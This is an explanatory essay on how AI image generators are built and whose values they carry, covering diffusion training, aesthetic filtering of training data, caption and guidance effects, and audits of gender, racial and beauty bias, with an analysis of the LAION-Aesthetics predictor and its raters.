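# Whose Values AI Image Generators Carry, and Whether the Public Can Change Them

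## How an image generator is built, and where judgements of value enter it

A text-to-image model is a computer program that turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. Such programs reached a mass audience in 2022, when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which early on had 10 million users a month, according to *Intersectional analysis of visual generative AI* (Jääskeläinen, Sharma and colleagues, 2025). Use has grown since then, and people now make 4 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

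Images 2.6, which OpenAI released in November 2026, is one of a handful of leading generators. Google's newest is Nano Banana 3, which Alessio and Segaran (2026), in *Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images*, describe as the company's most precise image model. In *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), Black Forest Labs advertises finished pictures in about three seconds. It lets other companies license the model and retrain it on their own material. Midjourney, known for the distinctive look of its pictures, has reached version 8.2. There are also strong Chinese rivals, such as ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro. In September 2026 it scored three points below Google's earlier Nano Banana 2, a gap within the margin of error, on Arena, a website whose users vote between pictures without knowing which model made them. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference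 and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the scores.

No prompt specifies everything in a picture. Somebody who types "a portrait of a good doctor" names a subject and a format. The program fills in the rest, including the doctor's age, sex, skin colour and clothes, the room, the light, and what makes the doctor a good one. To find out whose judgement it draws on, this section first follows a prompt through the finished program and then looks at how people built it.

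### From the words to the picture

The first component is a text encoder, which converts the prompt into a long list of numbers called an embedding. The numbers work like coordinates on a map, with "good doctor" close to "kind physician" and far from "rusty bicycle".

The best-known encoder of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. One half of CLIP handles text and the other handles pictures, and both produce coordinates on the same map. OpenAI trained it on batches of captioned pictures, comparing every picture in a batch with every caption and adjusting the program so that true pairs moved closer together and false pairs moved apart. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, which is near 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. *BlendFusion* (2026), which describes a way of manufacturing training pictures,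 uses a score of this kind to throw out pictures that do not match their captions. Many recent generators take their embeddings from a large language model instead, which does the same job. Both kinds of coordinates carry associations. If most of the pictures that people captioned "doctor" showed men in white coats, the word's coordinates end up near those of pictures of men in white coats.

The second component makes the picture by removing noise. During training, engineers take a real picture and mix it with random static in a known proportion. In the notation of the SeFi Team's *SeFi-Image* (2026), slightly simplified, the mixture is

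x(t) = (1 − t) · noise + t · picture

so that t = 0 is pure static, t = 1 is the clean picture, and at t = 0.3 static has a weight of 70 per cent. The program receives the mixture, the value of t and the embedding of the caption. Its task is to predict the difference between the picture and the noise, which amounts to the direction in which the mixture has to move to become a picture. The engineers measure the squared error of the guess and adjust the program to reduce it. After a very large number of these exercises, the program can start from static with no picture behind it: it predicts a direction, takes a small step, predicts again, and continues until t reaches 1. Most models do this on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder then expands the result into pixels.

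The prompt steers every step. Cybernetic Forests' *How to Read an AI Image*, an essay about OpenAI's older model DALL-E 2, compares the process to looking for a constellation that somebody has told you is there. The program treats the prompt as the caption of a picture already hidden in the static. The same prompt gives different pictures from different static, so the program reproduces a range of likely pictures. The essay is therefore a little loose when it describes the result as the most average cat (or kiss, or flower) that the static allows. The description is still useful, because pairings that were common in the training pictures come out often and rare ones seldom do.

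The generator also settles broad features before fine ones. *SeFi-Image* makes this order part of its design. Its first phase cleans up only the layer that holds objects and layout, the second works on layout and texture together, with layout slightly ahead, and the third finishes the texture. The generator settles whether the doctor stands in a hospital corridor or a tent well before it settles the weave of the coat. No step in this procedure defines a good doctor, so whatever the portrait implies about goodness must have entered earlier, when the model was built.

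### Who decides what during the building

Building an image generator starts with a collection of captioned pictures. The first people whose judgement matters are those who took, posted and labelled the pictures, mostly with no thought of AI training. Cybernetic Forests adds the people who decided how to gather and filter the collection, and the workers they hired to carry out those decisions.

Early models learned from billions of pictures scraped from the web. The origin of current collections is harder to establish. Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) reports more than a billion images for FLUX 3, from public datasets, licensed collections, private suppliers, vendors who made pictures to order, and earlier FLUX models. The company says it did not use crawlers, the programs that gather material from websites automatically.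 But the form counts web collections compiled by others under a different heading, so many of the pictures may still have come from the web originally.

Developers then filter out most of the data they have. *Mage-Flow* (2026) starts from roughly 10 billion pairs of pictures and text and keeps about 1.3 billion. *Lens* (2026) first removes broken and very small files, then sexual content, then every picture that scores below 3 on an aesthetic predictor, a program that gives each picture a single number meant to predict how much people would like it. Further filters deal with watermarks, blur, exposure and duplicates, and about 800 million pictures remain. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) raises its minimum aesthetic score from 3.0 to 4.6 during pre-training, and later stages add a second evaluator with its own scale and a cut-off of 60, then 65. Company staff choose these cut-offs, but the predictor's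 scores depend on the people whose ratings were used to train it, and few of them can have known that they were helping to decide which pictures an image generator would learn from.

Developers also rewrite the captions. For *SeFi-Image*, a captioning program re-described all 450 million pictures under instructions to be accurate and avoid subjective language. A captioner that follows those instructions will write "a smiling woman in a white coat with a stethoscope" rather than "a good doctor". For the example prompt, the link between "good" and any visible feature then has to come mainly from other sources, presumably the language that the text encoder learned and the later stages of training.

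In pre-training, the long first stage, the model learns from the whole filtered collection. In fine-tuning, it trains further on a much smaller set of chosen examples or judgements. *SeFi-Image* starts with 450 million ordinary pictures, moves to a mixture of 9 million, and ends with about 650,000 selected for looks and clarity. The developers use that last set specifically to improve the model's aesthetics, so whoever picks it has a good deal of say over the finished style.

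Fine-tuning can also use people's choices. Developers show somebody two pictures, record which one the person prefers, and use many such records to train a reward model, a program that scores new pictures in place of people. Ban and colleagues had around 5 million votes that visitors to Arena cast between April 2025 and June 2026. Elsewhere, the judges are paid workers. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) mentions data-labelling services and paid contractors, but does not give their number, countries or instructions.

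The last layer sits around the finished model. A company can run a safety classifier, a program that labels a prompt or picture as allowed or not allowed, before or after the model makes the picture. It can also add its own words to the prompt before the model receives it. Company staff write these rules, within limits that lawmakers set. The European Union's AI Act requires the first of the two Black Forest Labs documents, and a California statute requires the second. Both laws require companies to disclose information about their training data, but these disclosure rules don't cover how a doctor should look in a generated picture.

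### Looking good and being fit to show

All these stages involve two kinds of judgement. An aesthetic judgement is about whether a picture looks good. A moral judgement, as used here, is about whether a picture may be shown at all, or whether it portrays someone fairly. The two are easy to tell apart in principle, since a beautiful photograph can still be cruel.

Developers often apply both at once. For its fine-tuning set, *SeFi-Image* used an AI model to score each picture from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including aesthetics, composition, technical quality and political sensitivity. It then applied strict rules to remove pictures with pornography, severe violence or gore, watermarks, heavy blur or politically sensitive content.

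Two photographs of doctors might reach that filter. In one, a surgeon in a pressed white coat smiles under studio lights. In the other, a medic kneels at night over a bleeding demonstrator, half out of the frame. The second picture would probably lose points for composition and sharpness, and it could also break the rules on gore and politics. Any one of these problems is enough to remove it. A model trained on the remaining pictures will tend to draw a good doctor as clean, calm and well lit, even if nobody at the company had an opinion about what makes a doctor good. A preference about lighting and caution about politics have together produced something that looks like a moral view. That view is also hard to contest, because a person who objects to the portraits can't know which criterion to object to.

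### What a model draws, can draw and will not draw

When a prompt leaves a feature of a portrait open, the version the model produces is its default output. Researchers can study this default by running one prompt many times with fresh static and seeing which features recur. Jääskeläinen and colleagues examined 180 pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, using prompts built on contrasts such as wealth and poverty or citizen and immigrant, and concluded that the model's default person was white, able-bodied and masculine in appearance. Their study is good evidence that defaults have a pattern, but it was an interpretative reading of one older model and gives no rate that can be applied to the products of 2026.

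Deciding what a prompt leaves open is a judgement. Ban and colleagues had a language model sort prompts into strict, neutral and open, so that training would penalise unrequested additions only for strict prompts, where the user wants to be taken literally. If a user asks for a country road in an Impressionist style, for example, the image can include a woman or some flowers. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts without seeing the model's labels. They agreed with the model on 77.8 per cent of the prompts, and on 89.5 per cent when the only question was whether a prompt was strict.

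A model's defaults are separate from what it can draw on request. Someone who types "a good doctor, a woman of seventy in a wheelchair" may get an excellent picture from a model that never draws such a woman when the prompt is only "a good doctor". A company therefore doesn't address a complaint about defaults by pointing out that users can ask for anything, because everyone who doesn't think to ask still gets the default.

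A model, or a filter around it, may also refuse a request that the model may be able to carry out. From the outside, it can be hard to tell a refusal from other causes of a gap in the output. The Cybernetic Forests essay describes asking DALL-E 2 for photographs of people kissing. The sample showed only couples of a man and a woman, who kissed as if something stood between them. A lack of training images may not explain this, because a search for "kissing" in LAION, the public collection used to train the rival Stable Diffusion, returned almost nothing except women kissing women. The comparison is indirect, since DALL-E 2's own training data was secret. The essay lists sparse data, training towards other goals and content moderation among the possible causes of such gaps, and different people would be responsible for each.

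### Three tests of public influence

Ordinary people are involved at many points in making and using an image generator, whether by posting pictures, voting, working as contractors or buying the product. Whether they have any real influence depends on how influence is defined, and three tests distinguish the possible meanings.

- **Effect:** does the public's input change what the model produces?
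- **Representation:** whose input gets counted, and whose is missing?
- **Authority:** can the people who give the input set the question, or bind the company to the answer?

Suppose a company shows 200,000 users pairs of doctor portraits, asks which they prefer, and retrains its model on the answers. The next version draws doctors in warmer light, with friendlier faces, so the exercise passes the test of effect. But many users would rather have commented on why the doctors were all the same age, which the form didn't let them do, and the company can still discard the votes next month. The exercise therefore fails the test of authority, regardless of how many people took part.

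Real cases tend to be mixed. The version of Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 that Ban and colleagues retrained rose 69 points on Arena's leaderboard, which by the standard formula means it would win about 60 per cent of direct contests with the original. The votes had an effect, though they were only one of several ingredients. The voters were a narrow public, made up of people who choose to visit a site for comparing AI models, minus those the researchers filtered out as careless. FLUX 3 may have learned from its users less deliberately. Black Forest Labs says it may have used data from people's interactions with its models through its API, the connection that software developers use, unless they opted out. Anyone whose prompts end up in that data has contributed to the next model without being asked.

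In its announcement *Version 8.2*, Midjourney thanks its users for rating the images that made the new model possible. The company says the update aims to make pictures more "creative, bold, sophisticated, edgy and fresh", but doesn't mention any vote on those qualities.

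## What the training pictures and captions teach

Before any company filters pictures or retrains a model, the model's defaults depend on what people have put online and how they described it. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 learned from 2.3 billion pairs of pictures and English captions in LAION-5B, a collection that *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) describes as scraped from the web. Many of these captions are alt text, the short description that a site's owner adds for search engines and for people who cannot see the picture. The owner may have posted the picture to sell nursing uniforms or illustrate a news story. Newer collections are mostly closed to outsiders, so direct evidence about training pictures still comes largely from LAION.

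### Who is in the pictures

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, examined an earlier and smaller LAION collection. They used one program to find people in the pictures and others to label the apparent gender and race of each, almost 200 million figures in all. About 42 per cent looked like men and 35 per cent like women, and the rest were mixed or unclear. About 28 per cent looked white, roughly four times the share of the next largest group, Black people. For more than half of the figures, the software found no usable sign of race. Two human checkers agreed with each other about race only slightly more than they agreed with the software.

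To test whether such imbalances pass into a model, Girrbach and colleagues took more than 2,000 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they measured the share of women in the matching LAION pictures and had two early versions of Stable Diffusion draw 100 people. In a straight-line fit, the share of women in the LAION pictures explained about 64 per cent of the variation between words in the share of women in the generated pictures. The training procedure would lead one to expect this link, but the result is a correlation because nobody retrained the models on altered captions. The test was inconclusive for race because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white.

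### What captions leave unsaid

Caption writers tend to mention a trait when it is surprising. In the LAION pictures that Seshadri and colleagues sampled, 68 per cent of the captions for female mechanics stated the person's gender, compared with 30 per cent for male mechanics. So the pictures captioned "mechanic" with no gender stated show mostly men, and a larger share of men than the pictures of mechanics as a whole.

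Prompts usually leave out gender, as do some training captions. Women appeared in 25 per cent of the training pictures of engineers, but the share was 40 per cent where the caption stated a gender and only 10 per cent where it didn't. When asked for an engineer, the model drew women 10 per cent of the time. This matched the pictures whose captions were most like the prompt, though it looked like an exaggeration of the imbalance when compared with all the training pictures of engineers.

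Across 62 occupations, the generated pictures were on average 12.57 percentage points further from an even gender split than the training pictures. The gap fell to 4.35 points when the researchers counted only training pictures whose captions left gender out and were worded like the prompts, and to below one point when they used the training captions as prompts. The machine-written captions that many developers now use may almost always state a person's gender. That would weaken this effect, though comparable measurements on newer models are hard to find.

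### How 70 per cent becomes 95 per cent

Suppose a collection has 1,000 pictures with "nurse" in the caption, 700 of women and 300 of men. Suppose also that 68 per cent of the captions for male nurses mention gender, but only 30 per cent of those for female nurses do, the reverse of the pattern for mechanics. That leaves 96 men and 490 women captioned only "nurse". Women now make up 84 per cent of the pictures that best match the prompt "a nurse".

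The rest of the increase can come from guidance, a technique that makes pictures follow the prompt more closely. At each step, the program predicts how to clean up the static twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. It then moves further in the direction in which the two predictions differ. A number called the guidance scale, w, sets how far. In the notation of Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, slightly simplified, the program aims for

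p_w(picture | prompt) ∝ p(picture) × p(prompt | picture)^w

The first factor is how likely the picture is with no prompt, and the second is how well the prompt fits it. At w = 1 the formula gives the ordinary proportions. A larger w favours the pictures that fit the prompt best, so if the model has learned that "nurse" fits women better, a larger w favours pictures of women.

If the model draws men and women equally often without a prompt, and pictures of male and female nurses differ in no other way that matters, then guidance with scale w raises the odds of a woman to the power w. The odds start at 490 to 96, or about 5.1 to 1. With w = 1.8, they become about 19 to 1, or 95 per cent women. Without the help of the captions, the share would start at 70 per cent and the scale would have to be 3.5 to reach the same result, but in neither case did anyone decide that nurses should be women.

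Real models follow this arithmetic only loosely. Kim and colleagues generated faces for 33 occupations with FLUX.2 at scales from 1 to 5 (the default is 4), and the share of women in an occupation varied by 15.9 percentage points on average. Adjusting the empty prompt cut this to 8.4 points with little change in measured image quality. Much of the exaggeration is therefore unnecessary for good pictures. Other settings also affect bias. In the experiments of *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), using few denoising steps reduced it and using many increased it.

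### Stereotypes, from 2023 to the recent models

In one of the first large audits, Bianchi and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion's images of workers with US labour statistics in 2023 and found that the model exaggerated occupational stereotypes, according to the summary in *GLEaN* (Ding, Bent and Wendell, 2026). *Stable Bias*, also from 2023, and other audits found that whiteness and masculinity were overrepresented. A study of 134 nationalities found that offensive depictions were more common for people from Africa, South America and Southeast Asia. Jääskeläinen and colleagues also observed that Stable Diffusion XL tended to treat European and North American culture as the norm.

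Later commercial models still have strong defaults. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the original Nano Banana, in January 2026. He used four prompts that should mean much the same thing and generated 400 pictures per prompt with each model. Face-analysis software classified 96.4 per cent of the people as white. Their average apparent age was 32 for OpenAI's model and 27 for Google's. On gender the two models went in opposite directions, and the choice of word had a large effect on one of them:

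| Prompt | Women, GPT Image 1.5 | Women, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| an individual | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| a person | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| someone | 72.5% | 99.5% |

The software's racial categories are crude, but its labelling is unlikely to explain differences this large. Google's model did produce a wider range of skin tones than OpenAI's, and both companies have since released newer generators.

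The clearest improvement is in some averages and some prestigious jobs. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), Google's Imagen 4 drew women as half of its chief executives, none of its software engineers and all of its nurses. The sample was only ten pictures per job, and a model that draws nurses as women 90% of the time would produce ten women in a row about a third of the time. *BAFIS* (2026) reports that DALL-E 3 had an even gender split overall but leaned towards women in healthcare and social services, so a balanced total can hide the old division of labour between men and women. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) found much the same division in open models, with male developers and police officers, female nurses and librarians, and only teachers near parity.

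In *BAFIS*, German prompts produced less gender bias than English ones in most job categories but stronger ethnic bias. Any improvement is hard to credit to better training pictures, because companies may also have rewritten prompts or retrained their models to counter stereotypes.

### Beauty that nobody asked for

Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, studied how generators draw people with features conventionally thought beautiful or ugly. They built 1,496 short descriptions of a man, a woman or a non-binary person, with positive, negative and neutral traits such as "lush lips", "a hooked nose" or "grey hair". They fed these to two image models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Freepik's F-Lite, both directly and after a language model had expanded them, which produced 5,984 images.

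The researchers recruited 60 people in the UK to rate 1,200 of the images, with three raters judging each one. They sought women and non-binary people aged 18 to 35 who used visual social media every day. The raters placed 86.5 per cent of the images in the three lighter types of a six-type skin scale, and judged 74 per cent to show someone aged between 18 and 34. They put 22 per cent in the upper half of a six-point scale for nudity or sexualised content, although Freepik says it trained F-Lite only on safe-for-work pictures.

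Prompts with "ugly" traits tended to produce more sexualised pictures. But the largest gap in the sexualisation ratings was between men described in flattering terms and women described neutrally, so unflattering traits were not the only cause. The raters also judged non-binary people from "ugly" prompts to look younger than the women. The researchers had expected the models to avoid drawing ugly features, but the results did not clearly support this. Some prompts for women with narrow lips produced women with full lips, yet across the sample, pictures of women with negative traits matched their prompts best.

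The raters agreed well about skin tone and age but poorly about whether an image looked exaggeratedly ugly. They were a narrow group, and the study had no photographs for comparison. The prompts described particular features, so the 86.5 per cent does not measure how often these models would draw light skin for "a person".

*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) compares images from 27 generators, released between 2022 and 2026, with photographs of real people. The prompts named an ethnic or national group, a sex and sometimes an occupation, but never mentioned looks. A group of 550 US adults rated a sample of the generated images, mixed with the photographs, on a seven-point scale of attractiveness. The photographs averaged 3.10. All 23 generators with enough rated images scored higher, by between 0.34 and 2.06 points.

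Automated measures and human raters disagree about whether newer models are improving. The gap between Midjourney's faces and real ones more than halved from version 6 to version 8 by automated measures, but grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points by human ratings. Alvero and colleagues rely on the human ratings for claims about how attractive people find the faces, which is sensible because the automated scores match human ones only moderately well.

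The beauty of generated faces probably comes partly from flattering photographs online, but later stages can add to it. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that programs trained on people's choices favour attractive faces. Developers also filter training pictures by beauty score. Some advise users to write a "negative prompt", a list of what they don't want in the picture. Dinkar and colleagues quote suggested lists that include "disfigured face" and, for one model, "ugly".

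### Good people and criminals

If generators make ordinary people beautiful, they might make good people even more beautiful. There seem to be no studies of the prompt "good person", and the closest evidence is about single virtues. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 26,400 faces with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium, using prompts such as "Front photo of a trustworthy Black woman". The other traits were intelligent, sociable, happy and attractive, along with the opposite of each.

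They then converted every face into a list of numbers and measured how far the lists were from one another. Their score for a trait is

L = average distance to "unattractive" faces − average distance to "attractive" faces

so a positive score means that faces with the trait are closer to the attractive ones. Trustworthy, intelligent, sociable and happy faces had positive scores, and their opposites had negative ones. The result held for men and women in all three racial groups tested and for two different ways of producing the numbers. Only one of the scores, for sociable Asian men, was not statistically significant.

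This is decent evidence that the two models give virtuous and beautiful people similar faces, but no person judged whether the trustworthy faces were beautiful. The faces might be similar for another reason, such as a smile or softer light. The negative prompts are also worded alike, which could make "untrustworthy" and "unattractive" faces similar regardless of beauty.

Ding and colleagues used Stable Diffusion XL to generate many portraits for each of 40 labels, including "a felon", "a drug dealer", "a volunteer" and "a philanthropist". They combined the portraits for each label into one composite by aligning the faces and taking the median colour at every point. The composites for criminal and marginalised people had darker skin than those for white-collar workers, and the type of label explained 59 per cent of the variation in skin tone. Software was also more likely to classify the darker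 composites as angry.

A median composite hides less common features, so it can make a model's images look more uniform than they are. The team also used a guidance scale of 8, which may have strengthened the stereotypes. The significant links they report do not include benevolent roles, so the study doesn't show whether models tend to give benevolent characters pale skin.

The captions may help explain how image generators depict criminals. Girrbach and colleagues searched LAION-400M for 63 words connected with crime. In the matching pictures, people who looked Middle Eastern were about three times as common as in the whole collection, and Black people about one and a half times as common. White and East Asian people were 22 per cent less common. However, *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 attached negative attributes mainly to men, with no significant racial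 differences.

An experiment by Alvero and colleagues suggests that the connection between looks and character can carry over to judgments of real people. Participants who had seen very attractive generated faces rated job candidates in ordinary photographs as less trustworthy and less hireable. Retouched photographs of real people had no such effect.

### Does the model only mirror the world?

The claim that image generators simply show the world as it is is partly right about the early models. When Seshadri and colleagues used training captions as prompts, Stable Diffusion reproduced the gender balance of its training pictures almost exactly. But those pictures record what people posted and how they labelled it, and the outputs often don't match any population.

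Across all four prompts, one of the two commercial models that Balestri tested drew women 94 per cent of the time and the other 29 per cent. Neither is close to the real figure of about half. The share of people drawn as white, 96 per cent, was also far above the real share of humanity.

Occupations do have real gender imbalances, and a model could in principle just copy them. Kim and colleagues looked at 25 jobs with US workforce statistics, using four wordings for each. In jobs that mostly men do, turning up the guidance on FLUX.2 increased the share of men in 96.2 per cent of cases. In jobs that mostly women do, it increased the share of women in only 39.6 per cent. The researchers attribute this to the pictures the model makes from an empty prompt, which show more women than men. Guidance pushes away from those pictures, so on FLUX.2 the pictures of a job need to start at roughly 63 per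 cent women before guidance adds more. The worked example above would therefore suit engineers better than nurses.

Beauty scores provide another test because the same scale can be applied to both real photographs and generated faces. On one automated scale, white people in photographs scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than Black people. Among generated faces, the gap was 0.61, according to Alvero and colleagues. Two other scales gave different numbers but also showed a wider gap in the generated faces. The scales may be biased, but a constant bias towards white faces would affect photographs and generated pictures alike, so it can't explain the wider gap.

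Even if an image generator could reflect the world perfectly, someone would have to choose what it should reflect. Bianchi and colleagues compared pictures with the US workforce, while Kim and colleagues counted any departure from an even split of men and women as bias. In a country where nine in ten nurses are women, a model that shows women in nine of every ten pictures of nurses is exactly right by the first standard and 40 percentage points off by the second. Neither standard helps with "a good doctor", because there is no census data on what good doctors look like.

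## The automatic beauty score that chooses training pictures

Before training a generator, developers discard most of the pictures they collect, often using an aesthetic predictor to choose which ones. LAION, the non-profit behind the collections described above, released the best-documented example, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, in 2022. Its code and the ratings behind it are public, so researchers can trace its scores back to the people who supplied the ratings. Outsiders usually can't do this with the private predictors that many companies now use.

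### How a picture gets its score

The predictor starts from CLIP's embedding of a picture, a list of 768 numbers. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = b + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₇₆₈e₇₆₈

Here e₁ to e₇₆₈ are the picture's coordinates. In training, the program adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the sums for pictures that people have rated from 1 to 10 come close to the average ratings. The published code stacks several layers, but every layer is linear, so together they compute this one weighted sum.

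A simplified version of the score might use only two coordinates, one for how much a picture resembles a sunset and one for how much printed text it contains. With weights of 1.5 and −2 and a constant of 5, a sunset at (0.8, 0) scores 6.2. A travel advert with the same sunset behind a block of text, at (0.8, 0.9), scores 4.4. CLIP's real coordinates don't have such clear meanings, but they do reflect what a picture shows as well as how it looks, so a subject can raise or lower the score however well it is photographed.

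Developers then choose a threshold and keep the pictures above it. Christoph Schuhmann, the German schoolteacher who founded LAION, gives the results for the 2.37 billion LAION-5B pictures with English captions in *LAION-Aesthetics* (2022):

| Minimum score | Pictures kept | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

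Most scores lie close to 5, so a small change in the threshold has a large effect. Raising it from 5 to 6 removes 98 per cent of the pictures that passed at 5. There is a sensible case for some filtering, because few people want generated pictures that look like banner adverts. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes the lowest scorers in a sample of 39 million as unappealing pictures with too much text and little colour, and the highest as artistic or professional-looking photographs and paintings.

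### Which generators learned from the chosen pictures

The first Stable Diffusion models are the clearest case. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion*, the official description of the model, version 1.1 trained for 431,000 steps on pictures that were not filtered by beauty score. Version 1.2 continued from there for another 515,000 steps, using only pictures that scored above 5 and passed checks for size and watermarks. More than half of version 1.2's total training steps therefore used the narrower set of pictures.

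Stability AI later disclosed less about its training data. Its 2024 description of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large mentions only synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data", as Taylor, Agnew and colleagues point out in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026). They also found that developers had used the predictor on internal company collections, and that researchers often fine-tune models on the subset scoring above 6.5 or use the predictor to grade finished pictures.

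The practice has continued in open research. *Growing Visual Generative Capacity for Pre-Trained MLLMs* (2025) selects LAION-5B pictures with an aesthetic score above 5. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) use a cut-off of 5 for LAION and a similar collection called COYO. The cut-off and a minimum picture size together reduce about 2.8 billion pictures to 91 million. They also use the score to help choose which copy of near-duplicate pictures to keep. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies behind the leading commercial generators chose their training pictures with the LAION predictor, a model derived from it or something else.

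### Which captions get through

To find out what the score rewards, Taylor and colleagues compared the captions of pictures that scored at least 6.5 with those of all 1.2 billion pictures that scored at least 4.5. They used a statistic called pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which measures whether two things occur together more often than chance would predict. For a word and a filter, it is

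PMI = log₂ (share of kept captions with the word ÷ share of all captions with the word)

Suppose a collection has a million pictures, and 20,000 of their captions, or 2 per cent, contain the word "woman". If a filter keeps 1,000 pictures without regard to the word, about 20 of their captions should contain it. If 40 do, the ratio is 2 and the PMI is 1. If only 10 do, the PMI is −1. A PMI of zero means that the filter keeps pictures with the word in their captions at the same rate as the rest.

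"Woman" and "women" had the highest PMI of all the identity terms tested. Pictures whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely than chance to pass the 6.5 cutoff. Pictures were more likely to pass if their captions mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians, and less likely if they mentioned Jews or Muslims.

The absolute numbers differ even more. The subset scoring above 6.5 has 15,706 captions with "woman" or "women", 102 with "gay", 20 with "lesbian", 9 with "transgender" and none with "non-binary". "White" and "Latino" (with its variants) both have a PMI of −0.95, so each occurs at roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the rate expected by chance, depending on the base of the logarithm. But "white" appears in 9,617 captions and "Latino" in 26.

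These figures are based on the words in captions, not on who appears in the pictures. A caption with "white" may refer to a dress, and most captions for pictures of white people probably don't mention race. Taylor and colleagues raise this second problem because captions that mentioned Asian or African people did better than those that mentioned Europeans. They do not conclude from this that the predictor favours Asian or African faces. The comparison also leaves out every picture that scored below 4.5.

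The result for women is harder to explain away. Taylor and colleagues connect it with the "male gaze", a term from art and film criticism for pictures that present women for the pleasure of a male viewer, but their data on paintings fit this reading poorly. Only 3 of 1,923 nude paintings (0.2%) scored 6.5 or higher, compared with 693 of 14,112 portraits (4.9%). Pictures closer to glamour portraits may score higher, but the captions don't reveal how the pictures show women.

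### A museum's collection, scored

Taylor and colleagues also scored 249,351 pictures of works in the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached 6.5, including 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. Two Japanese printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, accounted for 55 of the 177. None of the 177 came from the departments of Islamic, Egyptian or Ancient West Asian art, or from the department that covers Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania.

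The researchers call this an "imperial gaze", in which western taste sits in judgement on everyone's art. Their own figures support only part of that reading:

| Department | Pictures | Median score | Scored 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 |
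| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Medieval Art | 6,887 | 4.70 | 1 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 |

Greek and Roman art had the lowest median score of any department in the museum, although Europeans treated it as the model of beauty for centuries. European sculpture had almost the same median as art from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. If western origin determined the scores, Greek and Roman art would score very well, and European sculpture and medieval art would score well. No works from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania scored above 6, but only about two would have done so at European sculpture's rate, so the difference is small. Islamic art scored above 6 more often than European sculpture, although its median was lower.

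A simpler explanation, which fits most of the table, is that the predictor gives high scores to flat pictures of recognisable scenes and low scores to photographs of objects. Taylor and colleagues accept that this may be part of the explanation. They attribute the Japanese prints' high scores to a long western fascination with eastern art. That is possible, but under the simpler explanation landscapes on paper would score well anyway. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare scores for similar works from different cultures, such as Persian and European miniatures or African and American portrait photographs.

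The harm is the same whichever explanation is right. If a culture's best-known art consists of masks, textiles and carved figures, a filter that favours flat scenes will remove most of it, even if the filter's builders had no view about that culture.

The 81,444 works on WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of art, provide a cleaner test of the preference for realism, because most of the artists are western. Of the 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a painter of Paris streets, 208 scored at least 6.5, as did 168 of the 170 by Antoine Blanchard, who painted similar scenes. Only 1 of Picasso's 762 works scored that high, and none of Dalí's or Warhol's did. All 4,968 abstract paintings scored below 6.

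The highest-scoring images show streets, mountains and faces that a viewer recognises at once, so "picturesque" may describe what the score measures better than "photorealism", the term Taylor and colleagues suggest. Photorealism doesn't quite fit because Impressionist paintings scored about as well as realist ones, and woodblock prints look nothing like photographs.

These results don't show how much the filter changed any generator, because the audit measured the predictor and didn't compare models trained with and without the filter. Most of the striking results also concern a threshold of 6.5, while Stable Diffusion used 5. Even at 5, the filter would reject more than half of the pictures in six of the eight departments in the table.

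### The people behind the number

The predictor learned from 428,632 rated pictures, which came from three sources:

| Source | Pictures | Raters | Average ratings per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) | 255,530 | members of a photography contest site | 210 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1.5 |

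Computer scientists built AVA in 2012 by copying photographs and votes from dpchallenge.com, an English-language website where amateur photographers compete. The members had not consented to this use of their pictures or votes.

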